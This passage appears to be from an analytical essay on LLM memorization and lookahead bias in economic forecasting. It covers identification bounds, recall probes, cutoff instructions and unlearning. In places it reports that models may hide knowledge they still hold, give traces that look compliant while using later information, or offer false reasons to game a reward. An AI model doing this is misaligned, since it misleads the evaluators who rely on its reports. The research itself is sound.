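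Manski's own work, starting in the late 1980s, asks what one can conclude about missing outcomes without assuming anything about them. Suppose 60 of 100 patients receive a treatment and 45 of them survive. How many of the 100 would have survived if all of them had received it? Nobody observed what the treatment would have done for the other 40. If it would have saved none of them, the answer is 45, and if it would have saved all of them, it is 85. In general, when the outcome y(t) of treatment t lies between 0 and 1 and z is the treatment a patient actually received,

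E[y(t) | z = t] × P(z = t) ≤ E[y(t)] ≤ E[y(t) | z = t] × P(z = t) + P(z ≠ t)

In the example, the lower bound is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 and the upper bound is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The width of the range always equals the share of patients whose outcome under the treatment is missing.

The result of Lopez-Lira and colleagues can be seen as the extreme case of missing data. Nobody has observed any of the earlier model's answers, so the bounds on the share of questions it would have answered correctly run from 0 to 1. Manski reserves the term *partial identification* for cases where the data rule out some values but leave more than one, so without assumptions this share is not even partially identified.

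Bounds of this kind are often disappointingly wide in medicine and economics too. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) considers the average effect of a treatment on an outcome that lies between 0 and 1. Before any data are collected, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data halve that range, but the remaining range often includes zero, so the researcher can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

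Economists usually respond by adding a weak assumption and seeing how much it narrows the range. In one of Manski's examples, data on three clinicians' patients put the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first group, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes more generally that identification is a matter of degree.

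The same approach can work for forecasts. Suppose a model answers 39 of 40 yes-or-no questions about past events correctly, and a researcher assumes that later text changed at most 10% of its answers. The earlier model would then have answered at most four questions differently, so it would have got at least 35 right, or 87.5%. If later text could have changed half of the answers, the guaranteed minimum falls to 19, slightly below the 20 expected from tossing a coin.

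The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the limit on changed answers. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A 10% limit might be believable for routine questions with predictable outcomes, but for a list of famous surprises it would assume most of what needs to be shown.

### Logical possibility and serious possibility

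Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether evidence can ever settle which theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a simple example. Knowing that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each rules out six oranges, but leaves open one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

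Some philosophers argue that every theory has rivals that fit all the same evidence. André Kukla offered recipes for producing them, such as taking any theory and adding that it holds only while someone is looking. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that such rivals are no more troubling than the old idea that an evil demon is deceiving us about everything, which threatens science no more than any other belief. Larry Laudan similarly complains that these arguments treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, attributes the thesis to an "impoverished account of induction".

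The same criticism applies to the two-worlds proof when it produces a rival explanation simply by choosing different parameters for θₜ. For the question about the fifty states, that rival deserves about as little consideration as Descartes's evil demon.

But critics of underdetermination generally accept that a concrete rival deserves attention. Philip Kitcher's challenge was "give us a rival explanation", and memorization is one. It is more than a philosopher's hypothetical, because it is known to occur in these models, as GPT-4o's unemployment figures showed.

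The underdetermination is also less permanent than in some of the philosophers' examples, such as Newton's physics, where no observation could reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that whether two theories are empirically equivalent depends on the instruments available at the time. Their argument fits this case well, because an outside evaluator cannot tell the two worlds apart, but a developer could do so by training the earlier model and reading its answer.

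### Thirty-nine out of forty

High accuracy often seems like evidence of recall, and it can be. Take the model that answered 39 of 40 questions correctly. If it has the same probability p of being right on each question, independently of the others, the probability of exactly 39 correct answers is

40 × p³⁹ × (1 − p)

Suppose the model recalls the outcome of 94% of such questions and tosses a coin for the rest. It will be right 97% of the time on average, and the formula gives it a probability of about 0.37 of scoring 39. A model with no recall but enough skill to be right 65% of the time would score 39 with a probability of about 0.0000007. The result is therefore about 500,000 times more probable under recall than under skill.

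However, a forecaster skilled enough to be right 97% of the time would also score 39 with a probability of 0.37. Against that explanation, recall has no advantage at all. What the score says about recall depends on how accurate a skilled forecaster could plausibly be:

| Accuracy from skill alone | How many times better 97% recall explains 39 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 517,000 |
| 80% | about 275 |
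| 90% | about 5.6 |
| 97% | 1 |

Asking more questions sharpens some of these comparisons, but not the most important one, between recall and 97% skill. If the model got 390 of 400 right, the score would favor recall over 65% skill by a factor of about 10⁵⁷. Recall would still only tie with 97% skill, because the two explanations give the same probability to every possible score. This is an identification problem, unlike the statistical imprecision of comparing accuracy before and after a cutoff when few later questions exist, which more data would solve.

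High accuracy is therefore evidence of recall only if one assumes a limit on how accurate a skilled forecaster could be. Sometimes the limit is so obvious that nobody notices the assumption. For example, no forecaster could match GPT-4o's record on unemployment from the dates alone, and predicting whether a share will rise the next day is hard enough that 97% accuracy would look suspicious.

On other sets of questions, a model can score much higher without recalling the outcomes. If 39 of the 40 events didn't happen, a model that always answered "no" would get 39 right without any recall or skill. Human experts' past scores can suggest how high a score is possible without recall, but a model may forecast better than they did.

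Even if we knew that the model had recalled all 39 outcomes, we would not know what it would have forecast without having seen them. A student who has seen the answer key may also be good at the subject. Similarly, the earlier model might have got 20 of the questions right, or 35.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues have proved that no number of answers can recover the counterfactual forecast without an assumption that connects the actual model to the earlier one. Some such assumptions may still be reasonable. Gao and colleagues, for instance, assume that a model's answer about a share price reflects recall if the prompt contains no news. Other researchers can examine that assumption and test some of its consequences.

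## Why a memorization test gives only a lower bound

Gao and colleagues' question about Kodak gives the model a date but no news. It is a *recall probe*, a question about an outcome that includes no information from which the model could work out the answer. A right answer is often good evidence that the model has memorized the outcome, but a wrong answer or a refusal is much weaker evidence that it hasn't.

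People can mean several things when they say that a model has memorized an outcome. In the Kodak case, they might claim that:

- the training text contained reports of the surge in the share price;
- the model's weights encode the surge;
- a given query brings the surge out;
- knowledge of the surge changes the model's forecast.

A model may read about an event too rarely to learn the outcome, or learn it and still not mention it in reply to a particular question. It may also name the outcome when asked directly but base its forecast on something else.

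If a model answers a memorization probe correctly, then unless it guessed, its weights encode the outcome. A failed probe shows only that one query didn't retrieve the outcome, and another query might. Neither result establishes that the outcome affects a forecast, because a request for a forecast is a different query.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues state this asymmetry as a general property: any memorization test gives only a lower bound on what a model's weights encode. Let K be the set of outcomes that the weights encode, and let R(q) be the set that query q brings out. If none of the right answers are guesses, then

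R(q₁) ∪ R(q₂) ∪ … ∪ R(qₙ) ⊆ K

Another query can only add to the set on the left, and however many queries fail, we can't rule out that K contains more.

Dropping every question whose outcome the model recalls in a memorization test, then scoring the model on the rest, may not remove the effect of memorization. The remaining questions may include memorized outcomes that the test missed, and the forecasting prompt may bring those out.

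### The same closing prices, asked for in different ways

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on every trading day from January 1990 to February 2025. They used one prompt to ask what the closing value was and another to ask for a forecast of it, each with and without the closing values of the two previous days. The table shows how often the answers were right about whether the index rose or fell that day.

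| Prompt | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| "What was", with two previous closes | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| "Forecast", with two previous closes | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| "What was", without them | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| "Forecast", without them | 74.3% | 43.1% |

A researcher who used only the forecasting prompt with previous closes would have seen roughly coin-toss accuracy before and after the cutoff, and might have concluded that GPT-4o had not memorized the index. The "what was" prompt shows that the model had memorized a great deal about the same dates. There are about 8,500 trading days before the cutoff, so chance can't explain the difference between the two prompts' results.

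The size of the difference is easier to see with a rough model. Suppose GPT-4o recalls a share r of the days well enough to get the direction right. On the other days it does as well as it does after its cutoff, where it is right with probability g. Its accuracy a is then r + (1 − r)g, which gives

r = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With the previous closes supplied, the "what was" prompt gives r = (0.808 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or about 58%. The forecasting prompt gives an r slightly below zero, which is no sign of recall.

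The word "forecast" doesn't block recall by itself, since the model still got 74.3% of the directions right when it had no previous closes. Perhaps it extrapolates from recent prices when it has them and relies on memory when it doesn't. The forecasting prompt also included an instruction to give a number even if the model could not predict perfectly, so that word may not be the only cause. Stored prices seem to have strongly affected one forecast and done little for the accuracy of the other, and no one could have predicted which from a recall probe alone.

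### Planting values in a model

GPT-4o's training text is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with what the model can reproduce. Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, got around this by inventing the data, a monthly series of 480 random numbers for 1980 to 2019. Because the numbers were random, they could not have been learned beforehand, and no month's value could be worked out from another's. Kotawala took copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model with public weights, and *fine-tuned* them (trained them further) on text that mentioned each value zero, one, five or twenty times. Each copy went through its text eight times.

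In one test, the model wrote its answer for a given month's value. The other test used token probabilities to rank five candidates: the true value, the same number with the opposite sign, the value for a neighboring month, a value from another invented series, and a random number. Random ranking would put the true value first 20% of the time.

With one mention per value, the true value ranked first for 13% of the 30 months tested, so the ranking provided no evidence that the model had stored the values it had read. With five mentions, the true value ranked first 67% of the time, averaged over four training runs, but the model's written answers in those runs had almost no correlation with the true values (0.035 on average). In the best run, the true value ranked first for 29 of the 30 months, but the model wrote the right number for only five. With twenty mentions, it wrote all 30 correctly.

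Ranking the true value first is easier than writing it, because the model has to prefer it to only four alternatives rather than to every number it could write. The model also tended to confuse neighboring months. When it ranked another value above the true one, that value was usually the one for the month before or after.

The ranking can also miss memorized values. With twenty mentions, it put the true value first for only 28 of the 30 months, although the model could write the true value for all 30.

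The four runs with five mentions varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Fine-tuning a small model on one series is also very different from training a commercial model on a large part of the internet, so Kotawala's experiment can't show how much written answers understate what commercial models have stored. But it shows that a model can have stored most of a series even when its written answers look like noise.

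### What recent models recall

Kotawala also tested commercial models. The main series, which the economist Kenneth French publishes online, was the monthly return on the US stock market minus the return on short-term government debt. The prompt named the series and month and asked for a percentage. Over three samples of 40 months, Claude Opus 4.7's answers correlated at 0.99 with the published figures. The correlation was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and 0.57 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

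Small changes to the test could hide much of this knowledge. When Sonnet 4.6 had to say which of two months had the higher return, it was right for 55% of 60 pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A model that could recall both values and compare them would have got nearly all of them right. Telling Sonnet to think step by step before giving a value lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.78. The choice of months also mattered for GPT-5.4, whose correlation was only 0.70 on an earlier sample of 40.

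Sometimes the scoring makes a model's recall look worse than it is. Opus 4.7's answers for average US temperatures in 30 months had a correlation of only 0.45 with the actual figures. Four of the answers were numbers such as "+2.1" for September 1998, which is far too low for a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit but plausible as a departure from the long-run average, which the US government also publishes. Without those four answers, the correlation was 0.995.

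Step-by-step reasoning may partly explain why two studies disagree about GDP. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points on unemployment and 0.15 on inflation, but 1.07 on GDP growth and 2.60 on industrial production growth. Its answers got the timing of recessions and recoveries right but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

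When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first published estimate of GDP growth instead of the latest revision, its typical error for the 2010s was still 0.55 points. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' study, GPT-4o missed the first estimates by only 0.15 points on average over a period more than three times as long. Crane and colleagues suggest that differences between the models or the prompts could explain the gap. They told Claude to reason step by step, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the number directly. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Crane and colleagues' measure gives more weight to large errors than the other study's does.

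Results for famous series don't carry over to obscure ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023 without giving it any earlier prices. It got the direction right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies in their sample and 48.6% for the smallest. A test that covered only small companies would have missed most of what the model had memorized about share prices.

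### When a right answer is good evidence

A single right answer is not conclusive evidence of memorization, because a model can also reach it by guessing, filling in a gap between values it knows, or staying close to a number in the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe positive evidence of memorization as conclusive, which is too strong when the evidence is one right answer.

A model can complete a long passage word for word by guessing. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier studied passages that the Pythia models, whose training text is public, can complete exactly. One was drawing code in which each line repeats the last with slightly higher numbers, so a model could continue it without having seen it. Another was a news article that appeared 783 times in the training text and whose opening doesn't determine the rest. The researchers sorted such passages into guesses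 and recall using simple rules about repetition, then trained a classifier on the models' attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The classifier could usually tell the two groups apart. They conclude that a significant proportion of the exact completions are guesses, even though all the passages were in the training text.

Numbers in the prompt can also make a model look as if it remembers. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Apple's month-end share prices from before its cutoff, its answers were off by 36.4% on average. When they supplied the two previous month-end prices, the error fell to 5.9%. They take such improvements as a sign that the test without prices had understated the model's memory. But with prices supplied, the average error was only 4.1% for months after the cutoff, whose prices the model could not have memorized. That average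 covers only ten answers, because the model declined to give the other seven. Still, an answer close to last month's price is usually not far off, so a small error is weak evidence of recall.

Checking the direction of the move instead of the size of the error doesn't always solve this. With previous prices supplied, GPT-4o got the monthly direction right about 74% to 76% of the time in a broad sample of companies before its cutoff, and 72% to 76% after it. Recall can't explain the later figures, and they are higher than anyone should expect from forecasting monthly share prices. Something in the sample or the scoring probably makes the direction easy to get right. The S&P 500 result is more convincing because accuracy with the same prompt fell to 54.4% after the cutoff.

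Series that change slowly cause a different problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also looked for memorization in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They predicted the value of an economic indicator from the embedding of a phrase that named the indicator and a date but left out the value. For each month, they fitted the prediction formula to the previous five years. The predictions for unemployment had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual rate, compared with 0.39 for a simple five-year average.

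They take this as evidence of memorization, but phrases containing only the date did almost as well, at 0.92. Phrases about neighboring months probably have similar embeddings, so the formula may have carried recent values forward. That would work for unemployment, which changes little from month to month, but not for GDP growth, for which the predictions were indeed useless.

Researchers can rule out such explanations in several ways, such as asking for exact values of something that changes unpredictably. GPT-4o's average error on the monthly change in US payroll employment was 0.00% over the 108 months up to its cutoff and 97% over the next 17 months. No forecaster could produce 108 such accurate figures from the dates alone, so the evidence of memorization is conclusive for those months.

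Another control uses related series that French also publishes, such as the difference between the returns on small and large companies. A model that only produced realistic-looking returns should do about as well on these as on the market as a whole. In one sample of 40 months, Kotawala found that Opus 4.7 came within a quarter of a percentage point of the market return 68% of the time, but at most 12% of the time for any of five related series.

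Kotawala also asked eight models for monthly returns on five series that don't exist, such as the "Brennan-Iyer mean-reversion premium factor". The three Claude models refused all 180 times. The other five models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, gave a number 295 times out of 300. So a precise-looking figure from one of those five models isn't evidence of recall until someone checks it against the true value.

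Dates after the cutoff show how well a model does when it can't recall anything, but only if it answers. For the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, Opus 4.7 gave a market return for eight and Sonnet 4.6 for three. The correlation with the true values stayed close to 0.99 for both. Kotawala infers that the models recalled the months they had read about and declined the rest. That is plausible, but Sonnet 4.6's correlation is very weak evidence because it is based on three answers.

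A model's recall can also weaken gradually before its cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that for most of their indicators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, possibly because people had not yet written much about those months. Comparing the months just before and just after a cutoff can therefore understate how well the model recalls earlier dates.

### From recall to influence on a forecast

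Accuracy alone is weak evidence of lookahead bias, so Crane and colleagues look at the model's mistakes, where later information can also leave a pattern.

The US government revises its GDP figures several times after first publishing them. The researchers asked Claude for the first published figure for each quarter and found that its answers for 1980 to 2019 were a blend:

answer ≈ 1.12 + 0.45 × first figure + 0.26 × revised figure

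If the model had kept the first and revised figures separate, the revised figure would not have helped to predict its answers. A model that mixes them in memory can't accurately simulate a forecaster of the time, who would have had only the first figure.

They also tested whether information about the next quarter affects the estimate for the current one, this time telling the model not to use anything from after the current quarter. They compared the model's errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters expected. A simple comparison showed no link. When they also accounted for current and recent growth and for the forecasters' expectation, a surprise one point higher went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. There was no clear link over the whole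 period with 2020 included, and they call the evidence preliminary.

These tests concern estimates of the past. Sarkar and Vafa's test comes closer to showing that memorization influenced a forecast. In it, a model read earnings calls from 2019 and named Covid-19 as a risk, and neither skill nor luck could have produced a name that didn't exist yet. "A pandemic" would have been weaker evidence, because a cautious analyst might have listed that too.

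Even this test gives only a lower bound on memorization. A model that didn't mention Covid-19 may still have given more weight to, say, supply problems because of what it had read about 2020. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also point out that such tests depend on particular historical events, and few events leave a marker as clear as a new name. According to Crane and colleagues, Sarkar and Vafa also found that a model could often "forecast" the winners of close elections. That result is harder to interpret, since a good forecaster would get some of the winners right.

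Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of US inflation were largely inaccurate, although its simulated forecasts for past dates were comparable to existing benchmarks. This difference could arise because ChatGPT recalled past inflation rates, or because inflation was harder to predict during the real-time period. Testing ChatGPT's recall could show that it has stored those past rates, but not that it used them in the simulated forecasts.

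### What would give an upper bound

The most direct way to put a limit on memorization is to show that the model's training text contains nothing written after the forecast date. The model then can't have stored the outcome, so no question could retrieve it. Searching the training text for the outcome itself isn't enough, because other text written after that date can still shift the forecast indirectly. Outsiders usually can't do either check, because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text.

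An evaluator could also set a limit by finding out how sensitive a probe is. Suppose a probe brings out a share d of the outcomes in a test and never mistakes a guess for recall. If it detects at least a share s of everything the model has stored, then the stored share k satisfies

d ≤ k ≤ d / s

For example, if a probe recovers 10% of the outcomes and detects at least half of what the model has stored, the model has stored at most 20% of the outcomes.

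The sensitivity s is hard to estimate. In Kotawala's best run with five mentions, the written answers revealed five values while the ranking pointed to about 29, so s was roughly 0.17. At that sensitivity, a probe that brings out 10% of the outcomes is consistent with a model that has stored about 58% of them. For the S&P 500 forecasting prompt with previous closes, s was close to zero, so a failed probe would set no useful limit on how much the model had stored. A developer could estimate s by planting invented values in a model's training text, but the estimate would apply only to outcomes that resemble the planted ones. Outsiders can't plant values in a commercial model's original training text. They could fine-tune some models on invented values, but those may be easier or harder to bring out than values learned in the original training.

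Kotawala tries to limit the influence on a forecast instead. The formula gives the largest share of a trading signal's apparent success that could come from recall of market returns:

largest share = min(1, |correlation of recalled with true returns| / |correlation of the signal with true returns|)

One published news-based strategy had a signal whose correlation with the market was about 0.07. Every model whose recall Kotawala could measure had a recall correlation larger than that in absolute value, so the limit was 100%. The limit was also 100% in every other case Kotawala examined, so it never ruled anything out.

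A model's answers alone do set an upper limit on how much correct recall contributed to them. If a model gets 60% of the questions in a test right, correct recall can explain at most 60% of its answers in that test. But this doesn't limit what the model has stored or what a different prompt would bring out, and for the model that answered 39 of 40 questions correctly, recall could still explain all 39.

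## Telling or training a model to forget

Telling a model to "use nothing after 2010" doesn't remove what it knows about later years, but the instruction could still be useful if the model then answered as though it had never read about them. Researchers who rely on such instructions assume that *simulated ignorance*, in which a model that may know the outcome follows an instruction to answer as if it didn't, gives the same results as *true ignorance*, in which the outcome appears nowhere in the model's training text or prompt.

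Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and about 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest training cutoff, so their outcomes could have been in every model's training data. The other 276 or so resolved after the latest cutoff, so their outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

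Each model answered under four conditions. The researchers either gave no cutoff or told the model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and they either asked for a probability directly or asked the model to write out its reasoning first. They ran every question three times per condition and averaged the probabilities. Their measure of failure is

gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

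If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. When the models answered directly, the instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed the most on business questions (91%) and the least on politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress.

Written reasoning didn't help much. Without the cutoff instruction, it narrowed the gap by making forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. With the instruction, the gap grew slightly:

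| Gap under the cutoff instruction | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through problems at length before answering, had larger gaps even though their written reasoning, or *trace*, almost always appeared to follow the cutoff. An automated check by GPT-4o found no reference to anything after the cutoff in 98.8% of their traces, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace without such references doesn't show that a forecast is free of later knowledge.

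That conclusion is sound, but the further claim that reasoning training makes simulated ignorance worse is less well supported. It is based on three models, which may simply have memorized more. The difference between 98.8% and 98.2% also means little, since human reviewers disagreed with the automated check on about 6% of a sample of 36 traces.

### Were the later questions harder?

A gap could also appear because the later questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The users' Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found the two sets about equally hard.

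The paper compares these with model scores of 0.11 and 0.24, which it labels simulated and true ignorance. That gap of 0.13 is larger than the gaps in the table above, which average about 0.07 for direct answers. Since 52% of 0.13 is also about 0.07, the 0.13 probably comes from models that had no cutoff instruction. The comparison therefore overstates how badly the instruction failed, though a gap of 0.07 is still more than six times the human difference of 0.011.

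The human scores do not correct for how far ahead the models had to forecast. Metaculus users could read the news on the day they made their forecasts, whereas the instruction limited every model to what was known by January 1, 2023. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the later set, so some of the remaining gap might not come from memory.

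Another check in the paper suggests that distance from January 2023 doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened abruptly, by about 0.13, at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened abruptly, by about 0.17, around January 2025. If distance were the cause, each model's scores should have worsened gradually and at about the same time. Scores for single quarters are noisy, but two jumps at two different cutoffs are hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions.

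Li and colleagues also compared these two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The models come from different companies, and GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model while this version of DeepSeek is not, so the researchers are wrong to say that the only variable is whether the questions fall before or after each model's cutoff.

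Still, general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions, since GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen, at 0.21 against 0.23. The lead could come from remembered outcomes or from fresher background news. Which one it was doesn't matter for a test of the instruction, because DeepSeek was supposed to ignore both.

In some traces, the model openly uses information it was told to ignore. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. Another model, forecasting a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, cited a report from November 2024.

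Together, these results are good evidence that the instruction doesn't make the model truly ignorant. The 52% figure is much less certain, because it combines the effect of leaked knowledge with any extra difficulty from the longer wait.

### When the later event is not in the question

Instructions work better when the question is directly about the information to be ignored. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The cutoff instruction succeeded about 82.5% of the time on plain facts, such as who was president in a given year, about 70% on words whose meaning had changed, and 19.2% on questions where a later event mattered only indirectly.

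One question of the third kind asks when the Tokyo Olympics took place, and the model is supposed to answer as if its cutoff were 2018. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize without being told that the pandemic affects the answer. Forecasting questions are usually more like this one than like the question about presidents.

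Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. The tasks differ, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found. A model can work out that someone in 2018 would have said "2020" and give that answer. An election forecast has no such answer to work out, and the model may not be able to detect how much its memory is affecting the probability it gives.

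Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step can backfire. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the model wrote down later facts as it reasoned about the topic. Telling it to first restate its cutoff and then list relevant facts with their dates raised success to 66.4%. The best prompt for each of the three models tested still failed on 29% to 41% of these questions.

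The rates depend heavily on the setup. Both studies gave GPT-4o the same basic instruction and counted a changed answer as a success, yet one reports 14% on the indirect questions and the other 57%. They filtered the questions differently, which may explain part of the difference.

### A cutoff of 2010 for US growth

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and instructed it to use nothing from after 2010. They varied which type of message contained this instruction. A *system message* contains instructions that a developer sets in advance, and a *user message* contains the request. The accuracy figures show how often the model was right about whether growth was above 2.5%.

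| Where the cutoff appeared | Accuracy to 2010 | Accuracy from 2011 | Refusals from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both messages | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction was only in the system message, GPT-4o did as well on the forbidden quarters as on the permitted ones. Its average error after 2010 was 0.05 percentage points. On quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, so the 98% can't reflect forecasting skill.

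When both messages included the cutoff, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. A forecaster who didn't know the outcomes would still have given estimates, even though a refusal may look like ignorance. An economist in 2010, for example, could have given a reasonable estimate of how fast the economy would grow in 2014.

The remaining 13 answers are hard to interpret. They missed by 0.59 points on average and were too high by 0.58 points on average, so nearly all of them were too high. Someone in 2010 might well have expected a stronger recovery than actually came, so perhaps the instruction worked and these are the forecasts an earlier model would have made. Or the model may have imitated the optimism of forecasters at the time, or shifted the true figures to avoid looking too accurate. We also don't know why it answered for these 13 quarters and not the others.

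Lopez-Lira and colleagues distinguish three explanations for refusals or worse answers: the instruction keeps later knowledge out of the answer, the model has learned to hide knowledge it still has, or the model imitates someone with less knowledge. All three can produce the same text, so the researchers' non-identification proof applies. The system-message results rule out the simpler explanation that GPT-4o lacked the later figures, because it gave them almost perfectly when only the placement of the instruction changed.

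The same researchers tried a moving cutoff with the S&P 500. For each trading day, they told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after the previous day, then asked for the closing value. The instruction lowered its accuracy on the direction of the move from 80.6% to 69.6% for days before its real cutoff. With the same instruction, it was right on only 42.2% of later days, so the instruction changed some answers but left much of the recall in place. The researchers also tested a fixed cutoff at the end of 2015 on days from 2009 to 2023. The model got the direction right on 97.3% of days before that cutoff and 98.1% of days after it, which it was supposed to know nothing about.

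### Training a model to respect a date

If an instruction isn't enough, perhaps training can make a model follow it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, did this with two open Qwen models, using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Each attempt had to list dated evidence before giving a prediction. If any attempt in a group relied on a claim from after the cutoff date, every attempt in that group received the reward

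exp(−0.5 × number of late claims)

so an attempt with no late claims earned 1 and an attempt with one earned about 0.61. Only when the whole group was clean did the program reward accurate predictions.

When the models ranked five companies by share returns, the proportion of late claims fell from 5.4% to 2.5% for one model and from 12.7% to 2.4% for the other. The trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on a scale where 0.5 means no relation between the predicted and actual rankings. The untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on comparison questions about events after both models' cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as confirmation of genuine prediction.

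The result doesn't establish that. The test questions covered December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic helped some companies and ruined others, and both models' training data could have included text about it. The comparison questions covered a different period, which may have been harder. More importantly, the program penalized only the claims that a model stated. Once those were gone, it rewarded correct answers to questions whose outcomes the model might remember, so a model could do well by using its memory and giving some other reason for its answer.

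*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a finer audit with the same weakness. It splits the explanation for a forecast into separate claims and estimates how much each one affected the decision. This shows whether a late claim was important or incidental, but it can't count knowledge that the explanation leaves out.

### Removing the knowledge

*Machine unlearning* is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Developers mostly want it for private or copyrighted material, but in principle someone could use it on all text from after 2010.

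Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend their proof to this case. Suppose a company retrains a model to forget, and an outsider then finds that it no longer gives the later growth figures. The new weights may be close to those of a model trained only on earlier text, or they may still encode the figures in a model that has learned not to output them. If the two models would give the same answers to every prompt the outsider tries, he or she can't tell which one the company made.

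In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught small models the birthplaces of invented people. Kaleem then trained some of them to stop giving certain answers, keeping their lower layers frozen so that the facts remained inside. Other models never learned those facts, so it was known in advance which models still held them. Tests of the models' answers barely distinguished the two groups, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Tests of their internal workings scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

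Looking inside the models helped, but it didn't settle whether real unlearning methods remove the facts. One internal test and a test of relearning speed both correctly identified the deliberately suppressed models. In models treated with two common unlearning methods, the internal test found no more trace of the facts than in models that had never learned them. But the treated models relearned the facts faster than those models learned them, which suggests that something remained.

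Other recent studies reached similar conclusions. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested twelve methods on image classifiers and found that most only suppressed information, though this is weaker evidence about language models. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add that reported success depends on what researchers choose to remove and keep, and on how they test whether the knowledge returns. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) recommends auditing the model's internals as well as testing its behavior, but warns against treating either as proof of deletion.

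Suppression could also make a model underestimate the chance of the events it was meant to forget. In Kaleem's experiment, a small model that had never learned a person's birthplace typically gave the right city a probability of about 1 in 8,000. A model that had unlearned the birthplace through one of the common methods gave it a probability below 1 in 100 trillion. Part of that drop came from general damage to the model, but part was specific to the forgotten facts. A model made to forget the 2008 crisis in this way might consider a crisis less likely than a model that had never read about it. Its forecasts would then be worse than the other model's, and a tester would underestimate its skill.

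Token probabilities can reveal this kind of suppression, but only by comparison with a similar model that never learned the facts. Anyone with such a model could use it for the forecasts and wouldn't need unlearning.

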